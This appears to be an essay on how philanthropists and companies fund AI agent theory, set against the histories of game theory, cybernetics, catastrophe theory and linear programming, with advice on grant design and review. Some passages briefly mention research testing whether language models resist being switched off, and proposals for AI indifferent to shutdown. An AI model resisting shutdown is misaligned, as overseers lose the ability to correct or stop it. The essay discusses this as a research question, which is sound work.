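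The last step is doubtful. Knowing that a chess program is trying to win can be more useful to its opponent than a complete description of its arithmetic. Developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which may make a simulator behave more like an agent with a goal. Systems have become better at long tasks since 2025, which weakens the claim that their agency is only an appearance. But a system can finish a long task without pursuing one fixed goal everywhere, so agent theorists can't count every capable system as evidence for the maximiser.

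### Who judges the work

A patron can also protect a particular view of a problem by choosing who judges the research. For example, Hounshell cites an estimate that military sources provided 75% of AI funding between 1954 and 1964. These funders could bypass ordinary peer review, which allowed them to build up a few strong centres, including MIT, Stanford and the partnership between RAND and Carnegie Tech. Work that ordinary reviewers might have rejected could be funded, but researchers elsewhere had less say in what counted as good AI research.

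Open Philanthropy also chose the judges for its 2016 review of MIRI, but this did not protect the theory from criticism, since most of them were unimpressed. The harder problem is that the work's value depends on how difficult it will be to align advanced AI, and many people who have studied that question closely did so because they were already worried.

### Money from AI companies

Other critics worry that companies, rather than philanthropists, now have too much influence. A 2023 study by Nur Ahmed and colleagues found that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from about 21% in 2004. Companies can offer high salaries, computing power and access to their newest models, and they have an interest in work that improves their products.

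Training models on human ratings shows how safety and commercial interests can overlap. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others developed an influential version of the method in 2017 as research on how to communicate goals to AI. It later became a standard way to make chatbots helpful and polite. This was useful safety research, but work on a problem that affects today's customers is easier to justify to a company than work on one that might arise only in a different kind of system.

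Companies sometimes fund theory, as when Google DeepMind's researchers proved the theorem about agents and world models. They also sometimes share the philanthropists' framing, though for different reasons. Gardner and Baulin suggest that marketing and interface design may encourage people to describe language models as agents. A donor might use the word "agent" out of fear of an AI that pursues goals relentlessly, while a company might use it to sell an assistant that completes tasks.

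### Whether the framing came before the money

Defenders of agent theory can reply that its assumptions did not come from sponsors. Yudkowsky was writing about AI systems with goals in the early 2000s, and in 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would tend to become maximisers of expected utility. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, despite its doubts. Some of the influence also ran from theorist to sponsor, since Tallinn has said that Yudkowsky's writing persuaded him to take the risks of AI seriously.

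They can also point out that agent theorists have examined their own assumptions. Logical induction was an attempt to drop the assumption of perfect logical knowledge, which Gardner and Baulin count as a flaw in the agent paradigm. Kosoy and Appel replaced the single list of complete hypotheses. In 2022 Garrabrant, then at MIRI, rejected one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

The condition Garrabrant rejected rules out some choices that seem sensible. A parent with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child. If the parent cares only about who gets the treat, that preference is inconsistent with maximising expected utility, because the value of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' values and can't be higher than both.

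This defence resembles the one Kevles and Geiger made for physics, and it is probably right about where the ideas came from, but it does not rule out selection. Donors who find a framing convincing will tend to fund people who share it, and those people will teach and hire the next researchers, so a framing can last because of money even if nobody was paid to adopt it. Garrabrant's and Kosoy's work shows that researchers inside the field could question its assumptions, but it is harder to know how many people never entered the field because they did not share those assumptions.

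## How far does the comparison with game theory hold?

Game theory's history shows that a theory can disappoint its patron and still become useful, but not how often that happens. Cybernetics, general systems theory and catastrophe theory were similarly ambitious, and they survive mostly as parts of other subjects. Studies of how research fields grow don't provide a reliable success rate either. Linear programming came from the same circle of researchers as game theory and helped the Air Force much sooner, because planners already had a clear task and most of the numbers they needed. Most of the differences between game theory and agent theory make the latter look like a worse bet for a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe. The main exception is that engineers may be able to build AI systems to fit a theory.

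### Three programmes that faded

Cybernetics was an attempt to build one science of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in a 1948 book. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system uses the results of its actions to correct what it does next. For example, a heater that closes half the gap to 20 degrees every ten minutes takes a room from 12 degrees to 16, then 18, then 19. Wiener and his colleagues thought similar mathematics could describe a hand reaching for a glass or a gun tracking an aircraft, and some of them hoped to extend it to societies.

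The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for a series of conferences on these ideas between 1946 and 1953, and the US military later paid for much of the research. According to the University of Illinois Archives, the community lasted about three decades after the conferences. Its American members worked mainly at two research centres. Artificial intelligence became a separate subject from 1956 and attracted much of the money and interest.

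Yet today's neural networks descend from work in cybernetics. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, who later chaired the Macy conferences, and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons that fire when their combined input passes a threshold. AI researchers neglected this idea for long periods. A funder who reviewed cybernetics in 1975 would have seen a shrinking field and probably missed its most important legacy.

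General systems theory was even more ambitious. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy wanted principles that applied to every kind of system, from cells to economies. In 1954 he planned a society for the subject with the economist Kenneth Boulding, the physiologist Ralph Gerard and Anatol Rapoport, the game theorist from Michigan. They met at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, which the Ford Foundation funded, so the foundation indirectly helped start this programme as well as spread game theory.

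One of Bertalanffy's examples was exponential growth. Anything that grows in proportion to its size follows the same equation, whether it is a colony of bacteria or the number of papers in a new science. But the equation doesn't explain why either grows or when the growth will stop. Boulding recognised the problem in 1956, writing that "all we can say about practically everything is almost nothing". The society still exists under another name, and ecologists and management researchers use some of its vocabulary. Agent theorists face a similar risk when they define an agent broadly enough to include thermostats.

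Catastrophe theory had much better mathematics. The French mathematician René Thom studied how a slow, smooth change in conditions can cause a sudden jump. He found that when no more than four conditions vary, the jumps usually take one of seven basic forms. In the most widely used form, the cusp, a system settles at a value *x* that satisfies

*x*³ − *ax* − *b* = 0,

where *a* and *b* are the conditions. Suppose *a* is 3 and *b* rises slowly from −3. At first *x* rises smoothly too, but when *b* reaches 2, *x* jumps from −1 to 2. Lowering *b* slightly does not reverse the jump. The system stays on the upper branch until *b* falls to −2, and then *x* drops from 1 to −2.

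The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied the cusp to behaviour in Scientific American (1976), with rage and fear as the two conditions. When an animal feels both about equally, it may attack or submit, and neutral behaviour is the least likely. A slight increase in rage can therefore make a retreating dog attack. Zeeman also modelled stock market crashes and a 1972 disturbance at Gartree Prison in England.

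*The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) describes how enthusiasm for the theory collapsed. In 1977 the mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler accused Zeeman and others of arbitrary measurements and loose reasoning. The prison model, for example, measured tension by adding up sickness, requests to see the governor and welfare visits. Rosser thinks most criticism of that model was fair. Thom himself worried that catastrophe theory might decline as cybernetics had, and in 1983 he conceded that the main complaint about its practical use was "in essence well founded".

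Thom worked at a research institute near Paris that French companies had helped set up, and Zeeman worked at the University of Warwick. Neither seems to have had a sponsor waiting for a particular product, so sponsors can't be blamed for the exaggerated promises.

Rosser argues that the reaction against catastrophe theory went too far. Mathematicians never rejected the theory, and ecologists still use its forms to study sudden collapses in animal populations, often without naming it. One study used the simplest form to work out how heavily people could fish for trout in the Great Lakes without causing a collapse. Sussmann and Zahler had dismissed Zeeman's stock market model because some of its traders followed price trends, which broke the then-fashionable assumption of rational expectations. After American share prices fell 22% in one day in October 1987, economists took such traders more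 seriously.

These cases weaken the argument that agent theory's early disappointments are a hopeful sign because they resemble game theory's. Early disappointment can be common among successful programmes and still count slightly against a programme, if it is even more common among failures. Suppose one ambitious programme in ten eventually succeeds, and that 80% of the successes and 90% of the failures disappoint people early on. The chance that a disappointing programme will succeed is then 0.08/(0.08 + 0.81), or about 9%, compared with 10% for all programmes.

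### Whether anyone knows the success rate

The "one in ten" in that example is invented, and none of the studies of how fields grow can supply a real figure.

Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, examined about 1.5 million papers posted online. They tracked each field's share of the papers and found that fields tend to rise fairly quickly and decline more slowly. Of the 72 fields they analysed, 66 fitted the same basic curve. They had started with 175 fields but dropped any with less than ten years of activity, more than one peak, or a peak too close to the beginning or end of the record.

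Every field in the final sample had therefore already risen and declined, so the curve can't show how likely a new field is to take off. The rule about peaks also removed fields that faded and later revived, and supporters of agent theory hope for that kind of revival. The rule might have excluded game theory, which drew early excitement and revived in economics decades later. A falling share is not necessarily a bad sign either. The total number of papers doubled every six years, so a field whose share halved in that time was publishing as many papers as before.

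*Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2023) followed 28,504 biomedical subfields and counted a subfield as collapsed if its citations fell exceptionally sharply over two years. The main definition gives 4,480 collapsed subfields (15.7%), and the strictest gives only 918 (3.2%). Both figures depend on the researchers' choice of threshold, so neither is a natural failure rate.

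Kang and colleagues' finding about which subfields collapse is more useful. They measured how far each subfield's work had spread beyond its own network of collaborators. Subfields one standard deviation below the average on this measure had about 74% higher odds of collapse than those one standard deviation above it. The researchers suggest that close-knit groups share assumptions and methods, so outsiders often can't reproduce their results. For example, research on regrowing heart muscle from stem cells was very popular until other laboratories failed to reproduce its main findings.

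Agent theory has also circulated mainly within a small group. But it never had the burst of popularity that came before these collapses, and a correct theorem can't fail to replicate, though it might not matter outside the group. Funders were also slow to respond in biomedicine, where more than 80% of the collapsed subfields later received new grants.

In a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied ten fields that aimed to develop a technology. They asked when each could attract people and money without relying on a small group of supporters, which is closer to the question a philanthropist would ask. Eight of the ten reached that point, in a median of 18 years. The fastest, genetic circuits, took five years, and the slowest, meat grown from cells, took 63.

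Snodin and Kinniment warn against taking the 80% figure as evidence of a high success rate, because they preferred large fields and found it hard to identify, or find data on, fields that had made some progress and then stalled. The two fields in their sample that had not become self-sustaining were atomically precise manufacturing and a programme for reversing ageing. Both lacked early prototypes and had met resistance from mainstream scientists, but two cases are too few to show that these were the causes.

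Quantum computing, Alex Altair's example of theory that came before the hardware, was one of their successes. In 1993 it was a small theoretical subject that they did not consider self-sustaining. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could quickly factor large numbers, which would break widely used codes. By 1996 US government bodies were organising workshops and asking for research proposals. Theory did come first, but the field took off when a theorist found a specific task that governments cared about, and agent theory has not had a result like that.

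Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy, concluded in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) that the obvious ways for philanthropists to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. He chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk and partly because good histories existed, so they can't provide a success rate either. They also concern whether a field grows, not whether its ideas are good. Bioethics grew very quickly because American doctors had neglected medical ethics, and two new institutes with foundation money filled the gap.

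Muehlhauser's more worrying cases are cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology. He thinks advocates of both may have stunted their fields by appealing to the public before doing much technical work and by disparaging scientists in neighbouring subjects. Open Philanthropy similarly complained that MIRI communicated undiplomatically, although MIRI had published a good deal of mathematics by then.

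### Why linear programming paid off sooner

Linear programming is a fairer comparison with game theory than the faded programmes are, because it had much the same mathematicians, patron and period. Weintraub dates Dantzig's first model to June 1947 and his simplex method for solving it to August.

Suppose an airfield can handle 100 landings a day, and its mechanics have 280 hours. A small plane carries 3 tons and needs one hour of maintenance per flight. A large plane carries 10 tons and needs four hours. Planners want to deliver as much as possible. The best plan always lies at a corner of the range of possible plans, where the limits meet, so a planner using the simplex method moves from corner to corner until the total stops improving.

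1. With no flights, the total is zero.
2. With 70 large planes, the mechanics have no hours left and the total is 700 tons.
3. With 60 large planes and 40 small ones, both limits are reached and the total is 720 tons.
4. With 100 small planes, the total falls to 300 tons, so the planner goes back to 720.

This was close to a real problem. The Berlin Airlift took 14% of the Air Force's budget, so small improvements were worth a lot of money. The Air Force set up Project SCOOP to plan its operations with mathematics and computers. Early computers could not handle its largest problems, so the planners had to simplify them at first. "Almost at once" here means a few years rather than a few months.

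A zero-sum game can be written as a linear programme, so the mathematics can't explain why linear programming did better. The same method could have found the best strategy for an air war if anyone had known the payoffs. The table compares what the users of each theory had available.

| | Goal | Numbers | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming for the airlift | Deliver the most supplies | Mostly in Air Force records | Routine steps that a computer could run |
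| Game theory for nuclear war | Unclear, since the two sides shared an interest in survival | Payoffs unknown | Manageable for small zero-sum games |
| Agent theory for safe AI | Still under discussion | Little evidence about the agents that matter most | Logical induction far too slow to use |

Linear programming could not solve RAND's specification problem, which was deciding what to optimise, and better computers would not have helped. Agent theorists can argue that they are working on this kind of problem, since the goal of a safe AI system is harder to write down than one measured in tons of coal. That is a good reason for their work to be slow, but it also means that linear programming's quick success does not show how long their work will take.

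### What a late success is worth

The Air Force wanted to win or prevent a war, and spectrum auctions did not help with that. A funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI is in a similar position. A theory that succeeds only in economics would not serve that goal, and neither would one developed after the catastrophe.

As an air force general, LeMay had no reason to care whether young doctors found suitable hospitals, but a donor who wants to do good in general can count such benefits in full. This doesn't favour agent theory in particular, because most basic research has some unexpected benefits, and a donor looking for them could choose a field with a better record.

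A stronger reply is that a theory can be useful before it fully succeeds. Game theory changed how strategists talked about deterrence long before it offered reliable calculations, and agent theory may already have had a similar effect. Researchers now test whether language models resist being switched off, partly because theorists predicted years earlier that capable agents would. The prediction came early enough to be useful, although it rested on fairly simple arguments rather than the field's difficult mathematics.

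### Describing people and designing machines

Game theorists had to study people as they are, and people often don't play equilibrium strategies. AI developers have some control over how the players are built. If a theory shows that agents with a certain structure are safe, developers might build agents with that structure, and the theory would then apply to them. Engineers do something similar when they choose a simple shape for a bridge because they can calculate its strength.

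The best argument that agent theory could do better than game theory did is that developers may be able to train AI agents to have the properties a theory describes. Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems with no preference about when they are switched off is an example. He starts with a property he wants and looks for a way to train it, so he doesn't need to show that existing systems already have it.

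Agent theory is harder to apply because developers train modern AI systems instead of designing their reasoning directly. They choose the data and the rewards, and training produces a network that nobody fully understands. Developers could learn from a theory what to aim for and still not know whether they had achieved it. They would also have to want the safer design. The FCC could impose its auction rules on every bidder, but agent theorists have no such power over AI companies.

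The contrast is also less sharp than it looks, since game theory's greatest successes came from design too. Some bidders in the spectrum auctions hired game theorists as advisers, which probably brought their bidding closer to what the theory predicted. Using a theory can therefore make it more accurate. But the auction designers had well-understood goals and could test their rules with students, and their mistakes risked money rather than lives.

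### Size and ties to universities

There seems to be no reliable count of agent theorists, but the field is clearly small. RAND had more than 200 professionals within two years of its founding. Few of them were game theorists, but those few could talk to economists, engineers and physicists every day.

RAND's researchers also had unusual power over their patron, the Air Force. Hounshell recounts that in the early 1960s Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, tried to exert more control over them. RAND's president replied that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it immediately, and the Air Force backed down. MIRI's agent theorists had no comparable leverage when MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their work.

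A defender can point out that small groups are normal when a field begins, and that Nash did not need a large team. Singh and colleagues found that papers from a field's earliest stage averaged two authors, compared with 4.5 in its late decline, and that the early authors had worked in about twice as many fields as the later ones. A defender could also argue that university departments reward safe topics, and that researchers outside them are freer to work on strange questions.

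The comparison is convincing for how a theory is invented but not for how it spreads. Game theory became useful because thousands of economists learned it from textbooks and courses, and some of them had problems it could solve. A field without students has to find such people another way. Funding calls for economists and computer scientists to work on problems from agent theory may help, but they are recent, and nobody knows how many of those researchers will stay when the money ends.

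### Harmful spillovers

Some spillovers are harmful. A better theory of reasoning might help developers build more capable AI before anyone knows how to make it safe, which is partly why MIRI kept much of its research private. McCulloch and Pitts wanted to understand the brain, and their work contributed to a technology they could not have foreseen. In a more recent example, safety research helped develop training on human ratings, which chatbot makers then adopted.

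Agent theory has probably done little harm of this kind so far. Recent progress in AI has come largely from bigger networks, more data and more computing power, and logical induction is much too slow to improve a commercial system. But a theory too abstract to help companies build powerful agents may also be too abstract to help them build safe ones. Some results might still improve safety without making AI much more capable, such as a way to make an AI accept being switched off.

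The earlier model of a race between theory and deadline gives a rough idea of how large a harmful spillover would have to be to offset the benefit of faster theory. With a deadline ten years away on average and a lag like game theory's, bringing the theory forward by a year adds about half a percentage point to its chance of success. Bringing the average deadline forward by four to five months would cancel that gain. A few theorists seem very unlikely to speed up the whole AI industry by that much, at least with the kind of results they have published. But the calculation covers only the effect on agent theory. An earlier deadline would also leave less time for every other kind of safety work, so even a smaller acceleration could do more harm than good.

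### Game theory without the Air Force

Comparing two patrons also requires some idea of what would have happened if neither had paid. Strategic reasoning also developed outside the military. In 1930, 14 years before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, the biologist Ronald Fisher published an equilibrium argument for why most species have roughly equal numbers of males and females. Suppose a population has 100 females and 50 males, and each female has four young. The 400 young have 50 fathers, so each male has eight on average, and a parent can expect twice as many grandchildren from each son as from each daughter. Natural selection then favours parents who have more sons, until the numbers are equal.

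In 1967 William Hamilton developed the idea further by looking for an "unbeatable strategy" in species where brothers compete for mates. His concept closely resembled the evolutionarily stable strategy that Maynard Smith and Price described six years later. Biologists would probably have reached something like evolutionary game theory without RAND, but perhaps later and without an existing language of strategies and payoffs.

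Auction theory is a similar case. In 1961, six years before Harsanyi's general method, the Columbia University economist William Vickrey worked out how bidders should behave when they don't know what an item is worth to their rivals. He also proposed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values an item at 70 should bid exactly 70 in this auction. If the best rival bid is 60, she wins and gains 10, and bidding less could only make her lose the item. If the best rival bid is 80, she could win only by bidding more than 80, and she would lose 10.

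Vickrey found that this auction can raise the same amount on average as an ordinary one. In the earlier example of an ordinary auction, two people with values between 0 and 100 each bid half their value. The higher value averages about 67, so the winner pays about 33 on average. In Vickrey's auction, the winner pays the other bidder's value, which is the lower of the two and also averages about 33. His work was not fully independent of game theory, which already existed, but his step towards incomplete information did not depend on the arms-control contract under which Harsanyi later worked.

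Linear programming was also developed in the Soviet Union, where Leonid Kantorovich worked out a form of it in 1939 after a plywood company asked him how to divide work among its machines. Soviet planners made little use of his work for years, partly because the prices his method assigned to resources seemed to conflict with Marxist economics. Dantzig's version spread quickly with the Air Force's support. This suggests that a patron can matter more to how soon people use an idea than to whether someone discovers it.

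It is just as hard to tell whether other fields were bound to emerge. The American Society for Cybernetics notes that the birth of cybernetics can seem either almost inevitable, because so many subjects were converging on control and information in the 1940s, or unlikely without several lucky circumstances. Game theory looks similar. Something like it would probably have appeared anyway, but without the seminars, contracts and summer schools, its inventors might have taken much longer to find one another.

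Some of agent theory's ideas also have independent origins. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a theory of probability for people who have not worked out everything that follows from their beliefs, a problem that logical induction later addressed. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the first player's payoff is at most 1 instead of 3, so neither has a reason to change. Researchers connected to MIRI later showed how programs that are not copies could cooperate.

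A grant for agent theory probably makes more difference than another grant to a popular field, because few other funders are interested. But the work of Hacking, Tennenholtz and Google DeepMind's theorists suggests that universities and companies would have found some of the same results without MIRI's donors. The donors' money seems to have mattered most for questions that fit no existing discipline, such as how an agent can reason about a world that contains it.

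## What should funders and researchers do differently?

Funders should decide the purpose of each theory grant in advance, support researchers long enough to survive early failures, and set a date for a strict review. Researchers should make their work easy for outsiders to use and test, and publish what fails. The evidence for this advice comes mostly from weapons projects and biomedical research, so it is only a rough guide for AI agent theory. A funder who wants only to prevent a catastrophe, and expects powerful AI in about ten years, may reasonably spend nothing on long-range theory.

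### Why research is hard to plan

In the 1950s, some Air Force officers thought they could specify a new weapon so completely that manufacturers could order production equipment while engineers were still designing the weapon. A few RAND economists, led by Burton Klein, doubted this and studied how past projects had gone. Hounshell writes that every case study supported their view that a strict central hierarchy could not run research efficiently. Klein made this argument in Fortune in 1958, when many Americans thought the answer to Sputnik was better planning.

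Nelson (1959), who worked in Klein's group, reported that early cost estimates for aircraft, engines and electronics were often wrong by a factor of five or more, but improved a good deal once engineers had tested a prototype. He argued that trying to plan a large advance in detail would "lead to frustration and failure", and recommended testing several approaches early. Companies had similar trouble. In a survey of 120 large firms, the typical firm said 60% of its research projects never led to a product or process it used commercially.

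Nylon is one of Nelson's examples. The chemical company Du Pont let Wallace Carothers study a new class of long-chain molecules without a product in mind, because it expected any advance in a new field to be useful. The project turned to fibres when the researchers noticed that a rod dipped in one of the molten materials drew out a thread. Du Pont had a purpose but no detailed plan, which is a reasonable model for funders of theory.

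Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave a more general reason to begin with many lines of research and drop the less promising ones as results come in. Research produces information, and nobody can fully predict what they will learn, so at the start there is little reason to prefer one line to another.

Arrow also argued that private companies will spend too little on basic research. Hounshell thinks this conclusion, which Nelson also reached, owed more to the political mood after Sputnik than to the RAND case studies. The evidence on planning is stronger, but it comes from projects that had prototypes to test.

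### Grants that tolerate early failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. In 1984 the reviewers told him they were glad he had ignored them, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He later said he would have lost his NIH funding without strong results in time.

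*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examined whether more patient funding leads to more successes like game theory's. It followed 73 life scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder. HHMI funded people instead of projects, usually for five years at a time. Its first review was lenient, and anyone it dropped got two more years of money. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specific project and was hard to renew after a failure.

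The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on grants from NIH and similar funders. HHMI doesn't choose people at random, so Azoulay and his colleagues used each scientist's record to estimate how likely HHMI was to choose them. They then gave more weight to prize winners with higher estimated chances, so one with a 50% chance counted four times as much as one with a 20% chance. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed from before the appointments to after.

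An HHMI appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by an estimated 39% and their number of papers among the most-cited 1% by about 97%. HHMI scientists also published about 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful earlier paper, which suggests that they took more risks. The difference in output appeared only four or five years after appointment, so a review after three years would have missed it.

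These results have several possible explanations. HHMI scientists had more money, and didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded ones. HHMI's judges may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The scientists were already very successful and worked in a field where experiments give results within a few years. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily expand the programme. Their study is good evidence for giving proven researchers more time, but much weaker evidence for giving decades to an unproven theory.

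### Betting on rare successes

Coefficient Giving has a related policy called hits-based giving. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it said it was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the possible benefit was large enough. Its *Hits-Based Giving* compares two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Each prevents 500 deaths on average, so Coefficient Giving considers them equally good.

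Its examples of past successes include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's support for the contraceptive pill. It also counts its own grants, which began in 2017, to David Baker's laboratory. Baker was applying machine learning to protein design when few traditional funders would steadily support that work, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

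A list of successes can't show how often such bets succeed. In 2016 a sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How many hits does hits based giving get*, proposed a study to find out. The answer matters because very small probabilities are hard to tell apart. Twenty grants will all fail about 12% of the time if each has a 10% chance of success, and about 82% of the time if each has a 1% chance. Twenty failures should make a funder more doubtful, but they wouldn't settle the question. Funders of agent theory have made far fewer separate bets than that, and they may have to wait decades to learn whether one has failed.

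Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. Choosing between proposals makes this worse, because the one that looks best is often the one the funder has overestimated most. RAND's Charles Hitch described this problem in a published comment on Arrow's paper, writing that aircraft companies made optimistic promises when they submitted designs and that the Air Force tended to choose the more optimistic ones.

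### Say what the grant is for

Coefficient Giving does not fund a project unless it is sure what success would look like. For agent theory, success could mean making AI safer before the deadline or adding to general knowledge at any time. Game theory did not meet the Air Force's needs in time, but it added a great deal to general knowledge. A funder should say which standard applies before paying. Otherwise, if a theory misses the deadline, its supporters can always claim it is valuable for some other reason.

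A statement of purpose can be short. One grant might aim to give AI developers, within eight years, a way to check whether a system will accept being switched off. Another might support research on how agents reason about themselves, and count as a success if researchers in two other fields are using the results in 15 years.

RAND answered the Air Force's questions and also did research of its own choosing. Prasad and Schneider report that Air Force contracts made up 56% of its work in the 1950s and other sponsors' projects 7%. The remainder, more than a third, was research RAND chose itself and paid for with profits from its contracts, so the Air Force's contracts helped fund it too.

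The main drawback of a written purpose is that researchers may feel they can't pursue an unexpected finding. Du Pont would have missed nylon if it had held Carothers to his original subject. A funder can let grantees change direction freely and ask them to record when and why they do.

### What to measure

Early predictions are a poor test of a young theory, so a funder needs other signs of progress. It could count the theorems that outsiders use in their own proofs or software, the researchers with jobs elsewhere who have taken up the subject, and the vague questions that theorists have turned into precise problems other people can work on. Critch's open problems, now part of the UK AI Security Institute's funding call, would be an example of such problems.

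In the comments on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Nora Ammann of PIBBSS suggested a similar way to track ideas, borrowing the "readiness levels" that engineers use to describe how close a technology is to deployment. At levels one to three, an idea is too undeveloped to persuade people on its own. By levels five to seven, it has some evidence that outsiders can assess and has entered the wider debate. She thought few organisations helped ideas move from the lower levels to the higher ones. A funder could ask grantees each year which level their main ideas have reached and what would move them higher.

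Game theory would have scored well on these measures in 1960, when psychologists and nuclear strategists were already using it. But catastrophe theory would probably have scored well too in the mid-1970s, shortly before its reputation collapsed. These measures show whether a theory is spreading, which it must do to be useful, but they don't show whether people are right to adopt it.

People can manipulate citation and user counts. A small group can cite its own members and recruit its friends, so a funder should count only users who don't depend on its money. Under this rule, however, a good theory may score zero for several years. HHMI reduced the incentive to publish many minor papers by asking scientists to submit just five when they applied for renewal.

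### When to stop

A patient funder may end up paying for failure. Arrow noted that fire insurance makes people less careful about fires, and thought insurance against failed research would greatly weaken the incentive to succeed. This objection applies especially to agent theorists, because they can cite game theory's 50-year delay to explain away any lack of results. Lakatos's test for a declining theory can't settle whether a theory is failing or only slow, since it sets no time limit.

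Gustavo Manso, one of Azoulay's co-authors, offers a partial answer in his theory of incentives. A funder should tolerate early failure and reward long-term success, because people who expect a demanding review later have a reason to use their early freedom well. HHMI's record fits this fairly closely. It dropped 15.5% of the scientists at the end of their first term and 28.3% of the rest at the end of their second, about 39% in total. Strong results made renewal more likely at the second review but made no clear difference at the first.

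A funder of theory could hold a lenient review after five years and a strict one after ten. At five years, the funder would ask whether the researcher had done serious work and explained what went wrong. At ten, it would require clear progress on at least two of the measures above. Grants meant to make AI safer before a deadline about ten years away might need reviews after three and six years instead, because a ten-year review would come too late. The funder should write the dates and conditions into the first grant, before anyone has a reason to argue for more time.

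Arrow's other remedy was coinsurance, in which the insurer covers only part of a loss. The equivalent would be for a university to pay a fifth of a theorist's salary, which would give the university its own reason to watch the work closely. Independent researchers have no university to share the cost, so a funder that required this would exclude many agent theorists.

If a funder stops because its forecast of AI has changed, as MIRI's leaders did, it should say so publicly. Another funder that expects more time might then take over instead of assuming that the research was bad.

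People also need time to find other support, as Demski did after leaving MIRI. HHMI's two extra years let scientists look for new grants without closing their laboratories. If a funder drops one grantee in six after five years and pays those it drops in full for two more, the total cost rises by only about 7%.

Any rule strict enough to end bad programmes will also end some good ones. This rule would probably have stopped early work on neural networks. The loss is smaller if the researchers have published enough for others to continue the work later.

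### Choose reviewers who disagree

Reviewers may judge a theory too generously if they share its assumptions, or dismiss good work if they reject them. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, whether the mathematics was sound turned out to be a separate question from whether it mattered.

A funder can ask different people whether a result is good research and whether it matters to AI safety. Outside mathematicians and economists can say whether it is correct and new, and whether they would use it. On its importance to AI safety, the funder could ask one person who expects powerful AI to behave as a single maximiser and one who doesn't. Each should write down what evidence would change their mind, so the funder can check at the next review whether any of it has appeared.

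None of these reviewers should have a veto. Capecchi's reviewers were unanimously wrong. Coefficient Giving doesn't require consensus for its grants because it thinks compromise tends to filter out unusual ideas. Instead, its staff forecast a grant's odds of success and track how their forecasts turn out.

HHMI's reviewers were eminent scientists whom it did not fund, and they gave researchers detailed criticism as well as a verdict. Agent theorists would probably benefit from such criticism even if they lost the grant. In a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, the programme's fellowship lead agreed that PIBBSS should publish more about how it chooses people, and hoped that researchers outside AI safety would respond too.

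Open Philanthropy put weeks of work into reviewing MIRI, which would make no sense for a $25,000 grant. The donor who gave PIBBSS that amount said he did not know how to evaluate such speculative work and preferred to rely on experts. Small donors could share the cost of one thorough review and publish it.

### Keep a small field alive

Open Philanthropy found that the opportunities it could see in a cause depended largely on how much interest it showed, including its willingness to pay. It calls grants made partly for this reason "giving to learn". A funder who stops funding agent theory entirely will probably stop hearing about good ideas in the field, and young researchers will have little reason to develop any.

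Theory needs little equipment, so a field can survive on a small budget. For example, four researchers at $120,000 each, plus a yearly workshop and a part-time editor at $60,000 each, would cost $600,000 a year, about a third of what MIRI was spending in 2016. The editor could run a journal for basic research on agents, which PIBBSS's fellowship lead thought the field lacked. Arrow suggested that funders make more research contracts with individuals, because he thought a researcher's talent mattered more than their employer.

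One long grant would support this work better than many short ones. Prasad and Schneider report that as RAND took on many more sponsors from the late 1950s, each expected a different standard of work, administration grew, and researchers found it harder to schedule their time. RAND's work in applied mathematics dwindled in the 1970s and eventually stopped, though its move into social policy also contributed.

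Relying on one funder is risky too, because the whole field can lose its income when that funder changes its mind. Two or three funders could share the cost and accept the same application and yearly report.

A small grant won't guarantee progress, and ideas can survive in print without a community, as Pearson's long-neglected 1901 paper did. An active field is useful mainly because its members already know which approaches have failed. Their knowledge could save time if AI systems become able to help with the research.

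### What researchers can do

Researchers can make their results easier for others to use. Nelson's account of radio is an example. Heinrich Hertz built his equipment to test James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and he had little faith that anything practical would come of it. Guglielmo Marconi's radio was a simple adaptation of that equipment, and Nelson thought inventors would probably not have developed radio without something like Hertz's equipment to copy.

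Agent theorists could provide similar models, such as a short program, a fully worked small case or a test that shows whether a definition applies to a given system. Producing these takes time away from proving new theorems, which usually bring more credit. A funder who wants outside users should therefore fund explanatory work, such as a textbook like Luce and Raiffa's, separately from new theorems.

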